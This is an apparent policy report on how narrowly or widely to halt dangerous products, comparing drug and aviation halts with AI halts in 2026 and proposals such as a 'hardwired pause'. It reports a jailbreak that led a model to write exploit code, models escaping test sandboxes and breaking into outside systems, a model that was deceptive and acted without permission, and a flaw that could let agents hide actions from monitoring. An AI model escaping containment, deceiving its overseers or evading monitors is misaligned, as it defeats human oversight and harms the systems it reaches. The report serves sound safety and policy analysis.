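where p is the project's chance of success, V is what a successful drug would earn, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the failure. Krieger cites an estimate that 16% of the drugs entering phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works, eventually win approval. Suppose a competitor's exit raises the potential earnings of such a drug by half. The project is then worth more than before only if its chance of success is still above 10.7%.

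To see which effect is stronger in practice, Krieger followed 10,639 projects that were in phase II between 1997 and 2014. He compared how often companies dropped a project in the six months after a competitor's failure with how often they dropped similar projects for the same disease that had no recent competitor failure.

| What the failed drug had in common with the project | Change in the rate at which companies dropped the project |
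|---|---|
| Same disease and same biological mechanism | More than doubled |
| Same mechanism, different disease | Up about 18% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No clear change on average |

Companies therefore reacted more to bad news about a shared technology than to weaker competition. For instance, after Incyte's cancer drug failed in 2018, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a drug that blocked the same enzyme, citing that failure as a reason. Bristol-Myers closed three trials of its own drug of this type, which it had obtained in a $1.25 billion acquisition.

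Companies did not drop projects unusually often in the nine months before a competitor's failure. This suggests that most of those that dropped projects afterward were reacting to the news, rather than independently running into a flaw their drugs shared with the competitor's.

Companies dropped 1.2% of projects in an average quarter. That rate roughly doubled after the most relevant kind of failure, but they would still have dropped only about 2.5%. Many of the failed drugs were also ineffective rather than dangerous. A regulator that suspects a shared danger therefore cannot count on rivals to stop on their own.

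Krieger found that competitors benefited only where few companies were working on the disease and the failed drug used a different mechanism from theirs. In those cases, they became less likely to drop their own projects. Airbus's position in 2019 was similar, since it had one large competitor and its aircraft did not have MCAS, but it lacked the factory capacity to take full advantage.

A company in trouble can also recover by buying other companies' work. *Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2021) found that after the FDA issued a safety advisory about a drug on sale, its maker tended to spend more on research. Most of the increase went to acquiring outside projects, especially at companies with few promising drugs of their own. Investment can therefore move towards the affected company, although the study looked at safety warnings, which are milder than halts.

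### Who benefits from a wide halt?

These gains and losses give companies reasons to influence the scope of a halt. A maker that expects to be stopped while its rivals carry on has a strong reason to withhold warnings. Boeing was under heavy competitive pressure when it created the MAX. Dawn reported that Airbus negotiated a deal in 2011 to sell 460 aircraft to American Airlines, and that Boeing won back almost half of the order by offering a 737 with new engines.

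Boeing's promise that 737 pilots would not need simulator training gave it a reason to play down MCAS in the pilots' manual and to the FAA. But the missing record of the 2012 simulator test does not prove that anyone hid the test. All of this happened before either crash, so it is better evidence of the pressure to sell aircraft than of fear of a halt.

A company whose product is halted may want the halt to cover its competitors too. According to *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* (2002), shareholders lost less from a drug's withdrawal when many companies withdrew the same type of drug. The company may still be right that the halt should cover its rivals, because it may understand the fault better than anyone else, so a regulator should check the claim rather than dismiss it. In the MAX case, Boeing had nothing to gain from a wider halt, because the next aircraft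 it would have covered were older 737s, which Boeing also made.

Rivals that might share the fault have the opposite interest, so we would expect them to argue that the problem is limited to one product. Airbus did not need to make this argument, because no regulator suspected the A320. It said publicly that it was confident Boeing would soon emerge from the crisis. The two companies rarely compete on safety, since both depend on passengers' trust in flying.

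A regulator may also want to protect a manufacturer in its own country. Fortune (2019) reported that the FAA grounded the MAX later than many foreign authorities did, and that President Trump spoke to Boeing's chief executive soon after the second crash. This is weak evidence that the FAA favoured Boeing. Trump also complained publicly that aircraft were becoming too complex to fly, and the report does not show that the conversation affected the FAA. The agency had approved the MAX itself, so reluctance to admit a mistake could have caused the same delay. It later kept the aircraft grounded for much longer than Boeing had hoped and rejected the company's request to leave the faulty wiring in place.

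A wish to help Airbus does not explain why other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did. Australia and Singapore, which have no large airliner manufacturer to protect, also acted sooner. In November 2025, EASA ordered urgent changes to thousands of Airbus aircraft less than a month after a single incident in which nobody died. Most of the repairs took only a few hours, though, which made it easier to be strict with a European company.

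## How wide were the AI halts of 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Their developer, Anthropic, responded by cutting off every customer, while comparable models from other companies stayed on sale. Over the next four months Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also halted parts of their own work. All these halts were type-specific. Some stopped the use of a model already on sale, while others stopped a release or the training of new models.

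### Eighteen days under export controls

Anthropic had released both models, which were versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, soon found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

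The two sides disagree about what happened next. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, an administration adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company denied any refusal and said the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

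That afternoon Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model anywhere in the world, with criminal and civil penalties for not complying, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

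The halt also reached further abroad than an aviation order would have. When the FAA suspended the DC-10, European regulators could still clear the aircraft on their own registers to fly. Foreign regulators had no such option with Fable 5, because its users depended on a service that Anthropic could switch off. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a British MP and former minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting.

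Lutnick relied on a 2018 law on exports of sensitive technology. An export control expert said the Commerce Department had never used this power before, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Other experts doubted that the law applied, because people use these models remotely and export regulations do not control remote access. One company that lost access sued the government, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). But the controls ended after 18 days, probably too soon for a court to settle the question.

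### What was the danger?

The government had not published the order or its reasons when lawyers examined the case in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Officials gave the press several explanations, and each would justify an order of different scope.

| Stated reason | Scope it would support |
|---|---|
| Someone had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards | Fable 5 and any model with the same weakness |
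| Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models | Foreign access to any model with similar hacking ability |
| Anthropic had responded recklessly to the warning | Everything Anthropic sells |
| The government needed time to strengthen its own defences | Any model with similar hacking ability |

The second reason, from Lutnick's letter, fits the order best. It explains why the ban applied to foreigners and why it included Mythos 5, which already lacked some of the safeguards the jailbreak evaded. But it does not explain why foreigners could still use rival models, if those were about as capable.

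The third reason resembles the FDA's case against the University of Pennsylvania's gene therapy institute in 2000. But the FDA halted all of the institute's trials, while Lutnick did not halt Anthropic's other models.

Some observers suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Sacks denied any connection. Two weeks after the order, the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict a new model, which suggests officials had a broader concern about hacking, though they could still have treated Anthropic more harshly because of the earlier dispute.

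The conditions for ending the halt were equally unclear. Sacks said the government wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. But according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic could do little to meet that condition.

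The models returned in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. On 30 June he withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It was unclear which of these changes had persuaded the government, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

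### Could other companies' models do the same?

Anthropic argued that the government had singled out Fable 5 for a weakness that the whole industry shared. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic later reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the tests Amazon reported. It also reported that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

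These are the halted company's claims, based on its own tests, and it had a strong commercial interest in the outcome. Some independent evidence supports them. Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Claude Mythos at finding security flaws. GPT-5.5 was on general sale at the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's testers also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which works on a wide range of forbidden requests. Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5.

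But AISI had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic claims Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 80 security executives and experts who asked Lutnick to lift the controls described Anthropic's models as good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". In a Reuters report carried by Virginia Business, Joshua Saxe, the technology chief of an AI security firm, said Mythos was almost certainly the best model for this work, but only an incremental advance over others already available.

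The government's case depended on what the jailbreak exposed. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. If that is true, it matters little that weaker models could find the same few flaws, because an attacker could have used Fable 5 to do much more. Anthropic says the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, and that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the change. The researchers' assessment would weaken the government's case considerably, but this is Anthropic's account of it.

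On the published evidence, Anthropic was probably right that this jailbreak did not justify singling out Fable 5. Its warning about the whole industry is less convincing. Anthropic says every developer's safeguards are open to narrow jailbreaks, so the warning holds if any such jailbreak is enough to halt a model. A regulator could instead require proof that a jailbreak gives people dangerous abilities they could not get from models already on sale, and that standard would have affected far fewer releases.

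OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, tested how consistent the government would be. According to a source cited in Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), OpenAI and the administration both considered it "on par" with Mythos. The White House asked OpenAI to offer it only to a small group of approved partners at first, and OpenAI announced on 26 June that it would. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying he did not like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

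The limits on GPT-5.6 lasted about two weeks. AISI found universal jailbreaks that allowed the model to be used for long tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. As Forkast describes it, this weakness was more serious than the one Anthropic acknowledged in Fable 5. OpenAI still released the model widely in July, when it published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

The government had therefore begun to treat models of similar ability roughly alike. But under threat of prosecution, Anthropic lost a product that customers were already using, while OpenAI agreed to delay a release. The request to OpenAI had no more formal basis than the Japanese prime minister's request to stop the Hamaoka reactors. A June executive order had asked developers to submit advanced models for government review before release, but this was voluntary and officials had not yet set up the process.

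### What the developers halted themselves

The companies decided on the later halts, mostly because of how their models behaved during training and testing. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped all research in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting that work resume.

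OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards the results it scores as successful. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, but continued smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

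Separately, OpenAI thought that Astra, a model still in development, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. On 7 August it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. A White House official said the company had informed the government voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's own safety framework required the company to slow development until it had suitable safeguards.

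These pauses matched the risk more closely than a ban on one named model would have. A model without internet access poses less risk than the same model with it, and several models may share the same insecure test environment. OpenAI could make these distinctions because it could examine its own research case by case, although before the pauses it had not monitored every run in which models used tools. An outside regulator would have needed the same access to make them.

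| Halt | What stopped | How long | Did rivals stop too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Some training and internal use of advanced models | Two weeks for the main training pause | Anthropic paused some of its own training |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | OpenAI paused some of its own training |
| OpenAI, September | Training and some use of its most capable models | Until 1 October | No, as of late September |
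| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | No return planned for this version | No, as of late September |

In August Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In a post on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is the simulated setting in which a model practises its tasks, so this pause also covered only part of training. The two companies seem to have decided separately to pause.

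In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed before resuming training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

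Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the restart. On 22 October two organisations that evaluate AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The FAA, by contrast, set the conditions for the 737 MAX's return to service and checked that the corrected design met them.

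The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of halt because it stopped only the release of one version. OpenAI said the model was not among those in the September training pause, and it hoped to use the same base model for further training. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

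Mowshowitz suggested that Anthropic could hold back its next large releases in return, since it had a strong competing model. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, but dropped that promise in February. It argued that the world would be less safe if one developer stopped while its rivals raced ahead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. The summer pauses are a weak test of this argument because they were short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, only weeks after pausing some of its training.

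### A common cause in testing?

Other developers' models also broke out of their tests. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which models had reached real organisations during evaluations. One of Google's models also entered outside systems, during tests run by the contractor that had tested Meta's.

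The contractor's test setup is therefore a possible common cause. If it failed to separate the tests from the internet, halting Meta's model would leave Google's exposed to the same mistake. It would be better to stop the contractor's tests for every client until the contractor fixed the setup, and let developers keep using their models elsewhere. Anthropic's decision to halt outside cyber tests made sense for this reason, regardless of any faults in its own models.

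OpenAI found a similar problem with two of its outside testers. In August, OpenAI (2026) attributed their incidents to a combination of test settings, weak controls and more capable models. A setup that safely contained last year's models might not contain this year's, so it can be hard to tell whether the test or the model is at fault.

Testing different models in the same setup can help separate the effect of the model from that of the setup. In 122 test runs, UK AISI found 19 cases, spread over 10 runs, in which an agent went beyond the limits of the test. By its figures, Mythos 5 exceeded the limits in about 9 of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, in 1 of its 35. If the setup were the only cause, the two models should have had similar rates. But most of the cases came from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the runs were not independent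 and the true difference may be smaller.

Halting the contractor's tests also would not have prevented OpenAI's September incident, which happened in the company's own research environment. Developers need secure test environments, whoever runs them, and models that stay within limits even when those environments have security gaps.

### Who can order a halt?

The European Union has a clearer legal power than the one Lutnick used. Article 93 of its AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can first evaluate the model and discuss remedies with the developer. Since August 2026, if a developer does not comply, the Commission has been able to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

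The Commission's power under Article 93 covers models on the EU market, wherever their developers are based. If the Commission had used it against Fable 5, customers in other parts of the world could have kept the model. The Act generally exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so Article 93 is a poor tool for stopping the training of an unreleased model. The Commission would also have to deal with developers individually, so it could halt a whole class of models only by taking many separate actions, like the FDA with clinical holds.

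An AI Kill Switch Act is among the proposals before the US Congress. Florida's attorney general instead went to court in late September, requesting an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved OpenAI's guardrails. OpenAI replied that it was open to working with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". That answer serves OpenAI's commercial interest, but the incidents involving Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models also give it some factual support.

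## Which lessons carry over to a halt on AI training?

A halt on training would stop developers from making new frontier models, whereas most halts in aviation and nuclear power stopped people from using finished products. Some writers on AI have already drawn on these industries. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites the groundings of the 737 MAX and the Boeing 787 as precedents for stopping AI systems in use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons about legal liability and safety records from nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the comparison with drug approval and finds several weaknesses in it. The comparisons below with the DC-10, with German, Japanese and Chinese reactors and with halted drug trials do not come from these papers.

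### Is a model dangerous before its release?

The clinical hold is the closest precedent because it stops work on a product that is not yet on sale. But a hold protects the people who would receive the drug, and a training run has no equivalent of these patients. The sponsor can also keep studying the drug in the laboratory during a hold. If a model can do harm only after its release, a regulator could similarly let developers train any model and halt only the release.

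The best reply is that a model can do harm before its release. Carpenter and Ezell point out that nobody is likely to misuse a drug that never reaches the market. But a thief can copy an unreleased model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model elsewhere. They therefore ask whether large training runs should need approval. Kierans and colleagues add that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight.

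A training run is also easier to stop than a model that many people already have. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them much faster than a manufacturer can build another airliner. Perez warns that control over AI agents is divided among many actors, so stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

These arguments do not all support a halt on training. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. That is a better reason to cut off such tests, as OpenAI did, than to stop all training. The risk of theft justifies a halt only until developers can protect the weights. A longer halt would need evidence that a model might be dangerous even inside a well-secured laboratory.

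Any training halt would also need exceptions. The FAA allowed test flights while the MAX was grounded, and OpenAI continued smaller training runs to check its safeguards during its summer pause. If all training stopped, developers could still test safeguards on existing models, but not on more capable ones.

### A fault in one model, or an ability that rivals soon reach?

Most of the earlier halts followed accidents, but an AI halt may follow a test of what a model can do. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers base joint pauses on such tests. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

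The argument for halting training because of a test result, before any accident has happened, is that the first accident could be too large to recover from. The argument against it is that the test shows an ability rather than a malfunction. The ability to find security flaws, for example, is useful to defenders as well as attackers, and nobody knows how often it would lead to a disaster.

Whether to halt one model or the whole class depends on where the ability that prompted the halt comes from. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a second developer's model completed the same simulated network attack within about a month of the first. If a regulator had stopped the first developer for six months, a rival would have had the same ability for about five of those months. This is only one test, and two models that pass it may differ in other ways. But it suggests that the ability came from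 methods common to both developers, not from something peculiar to one model.

The nerve growth factor painkillers are a good comparison for some problems with AI models, because the drugs endangered patients' joints whichever company made them. Other problems are more like the faulty software in the Boeing 737 MAX, which one company had added to one product.

| What a test finds | Scope it supports | Closest precedent |
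|---|---|---|
| One model deceives its users far more than similar models do | That model | MCAS on the 737 MAX |
| A contractor's test setup lets models reach the internet | All tests that use the setup | DC-10s serviced with a forklift |
| Several developers' models gain the same dangerous ability within weeks | Every model with that ability | Painkillers that block nerve growth factor |

When rivals share an ability, the rule for widening a halt still requires an estimate of how likely an accident is, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can make one. Drug regulators know how to measure liver damage and how often to expect it, but AI has no established indicators of catastrophic risk. Tests also tend to cover only the dangers people have already imagined. For example, financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

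A halt based on an ability is also harder to end. Boeing could repair MCAS, but a developer may be unable to remove a model's hacking skill without making the model worse at ordinary programming. Ending the halt would probably have to depend on safeguards, such as secure storage of the weights or proof that outsiders cannot bypass the model's restrictions.

Perez notes that the 737 MAX and the 787 returned to service once their operators had made the required changes, and that neither grounding order set a return date. He surveyed 40 legal and policy documents on AI and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained when operation could resume. Japan's reactor shutdown also began without a clear condition for ending it, and some of the reactors are still idle.

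### What can a regulator justify without the developers' data?

Aviation regulators hold design files for the aircraft they approve, and the FDA can compare safety reports from every company testing a drug, as it did with the retroviral trials in 2003. Carpenter and Ezell found no comparable oversight of AI developers, who have reasons to withhold information about their models. American bank regulators, by contrast, employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

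Even with full access, a regulator might not know how far a finding applies. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all take the same molecule. But a developer or customer can alter an AI model after its initial training, and a small change may make it more dangerous.

A regulator without the developers' data can still justify halting a model that outside testers have shown to be dangerous, and it can test rival models that are on sale. It has a much weaker basis for claiming that an unreleased model shares the fault, so a long class-wide halt on training would be hard to defend on that ground. A short halt might be defensible if the regulator used the time to collect the missing data, as the FDA used its three-month hold on retroviral trials to separate the riskier trials from the rest.

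After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. According to Perez, a judge blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department withdrew the order and issued a new one with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this did not violate the judge's ruling. The case gives companies an argument against a poorly explained AI halt, but it would not necessarily prevent one.

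A regulator could get much of the information it needs without first creating a system of approvals. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, published in AI Frontiers, proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors physical access to AI companies and letting them read staff messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. This might let inspectors enforce a narrow rule, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, while leaving other work alone. But companies would have to reveal a great deal to inspectors from a rival country.

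### What would people use during a training halt?

Existing models could stay in service during a training halt, so users would lose much less than Japanese households did when their country's reactors stopped. China's response to Fukushima is a closer precedent for a training halt, because China held back new projects and let operating reactors keep running.

The strongest objection to a halt on training is that people would lose the benefits of the models it prevented. Better models might help to develop medicines or find security flaws before criminals do. This loss would be small at first and grow with the length of the halt.

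Older AI models may not be safe substitutes for new ones. Older 737s lacked the software that caused the MAX crashes, but an older AI model may have the same weaknesses as a new one and worse safeguards. A training halt would keep the older model in use for longer. If the halt covered only one developer, customers could switch to a rival's new model, which might have the same dangerous abilities.

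A training halt also poses a problem that aviation and nuclear regulators did not face, because AI models, unlike grounded aircraft, may become easier to build in secret while the halt lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause between the United States and China becomes less stable if both countries keep adding computing power. Each could then secretly train a more advanced model more quickly, and the other would have less time to respond.

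A large stock of chips would leave inspectors less time to notice a violation, because a training run finishes sooner on more chips. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. With ten times as many chips, the same run would take about two weeks if its speed rose in proportion, though the gain would probably be smaller in practice.

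### The proposals for a wider halt

Developers and their employees mostly argue that anyone who stopped alone would lose too much ground to rivals, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development. They did not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories wanted the option of a class-wide halt before deciding whether to use it. Having that option ready might avoid the improvisation seen in Germany and Japan.

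In September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety went further, calling on all frontier developers to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026).

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to Perez, it proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks on what new models can do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day, and OpenAI committed to accepting evaluators. These evaluators could supply some of the information that regulators lack. But Perez objects that proposals about the pace of development leave open who may stop a system already running, and under what conditions.

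The government could also order a halt itself. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring American companies to use all their computing power for inference (running finished models to answer requests) until the government has rules under which training can resume.

The most ambitious proposal is a "hardwired pause", which more than two dozen researchers set out in a working paper in early October 2026. It could last about ten years and would work in four steps:

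1. Governments register the chips that can train frontier models and check that nobody is using them for that purpose.
2. Manufacturers stop making such chips.
3. They instead make inference-only chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training new ones.
4. Owners gradually retire the old chips.

This would address the problem of growing computing power by shrinking the stock of chips that can train frontier models. Governments could enforce it through a few suppliers. In a column in Mint, three of the researchers explain that the Dutch company ASML makes all of the most advanced chip-printing machines and depends on mirrors from one German firm. The researchers would let scientists use training-capable chips for declared research at internationally supervised sites.

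The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause and that each can verify that the other has paused. The researchers compare it to containing nuclear weapons, not to regulating reactors. They acknowledge that more efficient training methods could make cheating easier to hide and that governments might miss some existing chips. Companies with approved models could also become monopolists, whereas a halt on one maker can help its rivals.

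A hardwired pause would also be slow to reverse. Regulators can lift a grounding order as soon as they have evidence that an aircraft is safe, but chip factories would need time to resume making training-capable chips. This delay would make the pause harder to abandon impulsively, but also harder to correct if the danger turned out to be smaller than expected. The plan therefore needs stronger evidence to justify it than a halt of a few months would.

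### The objections to drug-style approval

A class-wide halt can turn into an approval system if each developer must get permission to resume. This happened in Japan, where each reactor had to pass a new safety review before restarting. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about FDA-style approval of AI models therefore also apply to the end of a training halt.

They worry about enforcement as well as the lack of reliable tests. Developers might train models in secret or move to countries with weaker rules, and someone would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Their doubts are strongest if many small companies can build dangerous models. If frontier training still needs a huge data centre, as Fithian's figures suggest, a regulator could find most of the developers it needs to supervise, but it would still lack a reliable way to decide which models are safe enough.

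Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. They note that the FDA's powers developed over decades. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs from the market, but most new drugs did not need a review before sale until the 1930s. An AI regulator could likewise begin with the power to halt dangerous models and demand information from developers, then add approvals if tests improve. They acknowledge that with this gradual approach, a catastrophe could happen before the rules are ready.

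Some in the US government have opposed even voluntary review. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, compared a planned system for checking AI models to the FDA. Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the draft order made the checks voluntary and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. President Trump still postponed it because he feared it would weaken America's lead over China. Perez reports that the order Trump signed in June also did not authorise compulsory approval of new models.

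Görgen objects to the comparison with the FDA for a different reason. The draft assigned testing to the National Security Agency, an intelligence service that would have kept its evaluations secret, whereas the FDA is a civilian agency whose decisions companies can challenge in court. A halt based on secret tests would be difficult for a developer to contest and for other countries to trust.

David Sacks argued in May that the government should strengthen American computer systems instead of restricting American companies, because Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* similarly argues that governments cannot undo the spread of knowledge and should control the most dangerous uses of AI.

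These are good arguments against expecting a long halt in one country to contain a danger. They are weaker against a short halt, because a few months' delay could give defenders time to repair their systems. They are also weaker against an agreement that includes China, if each side can check what the other is doing.
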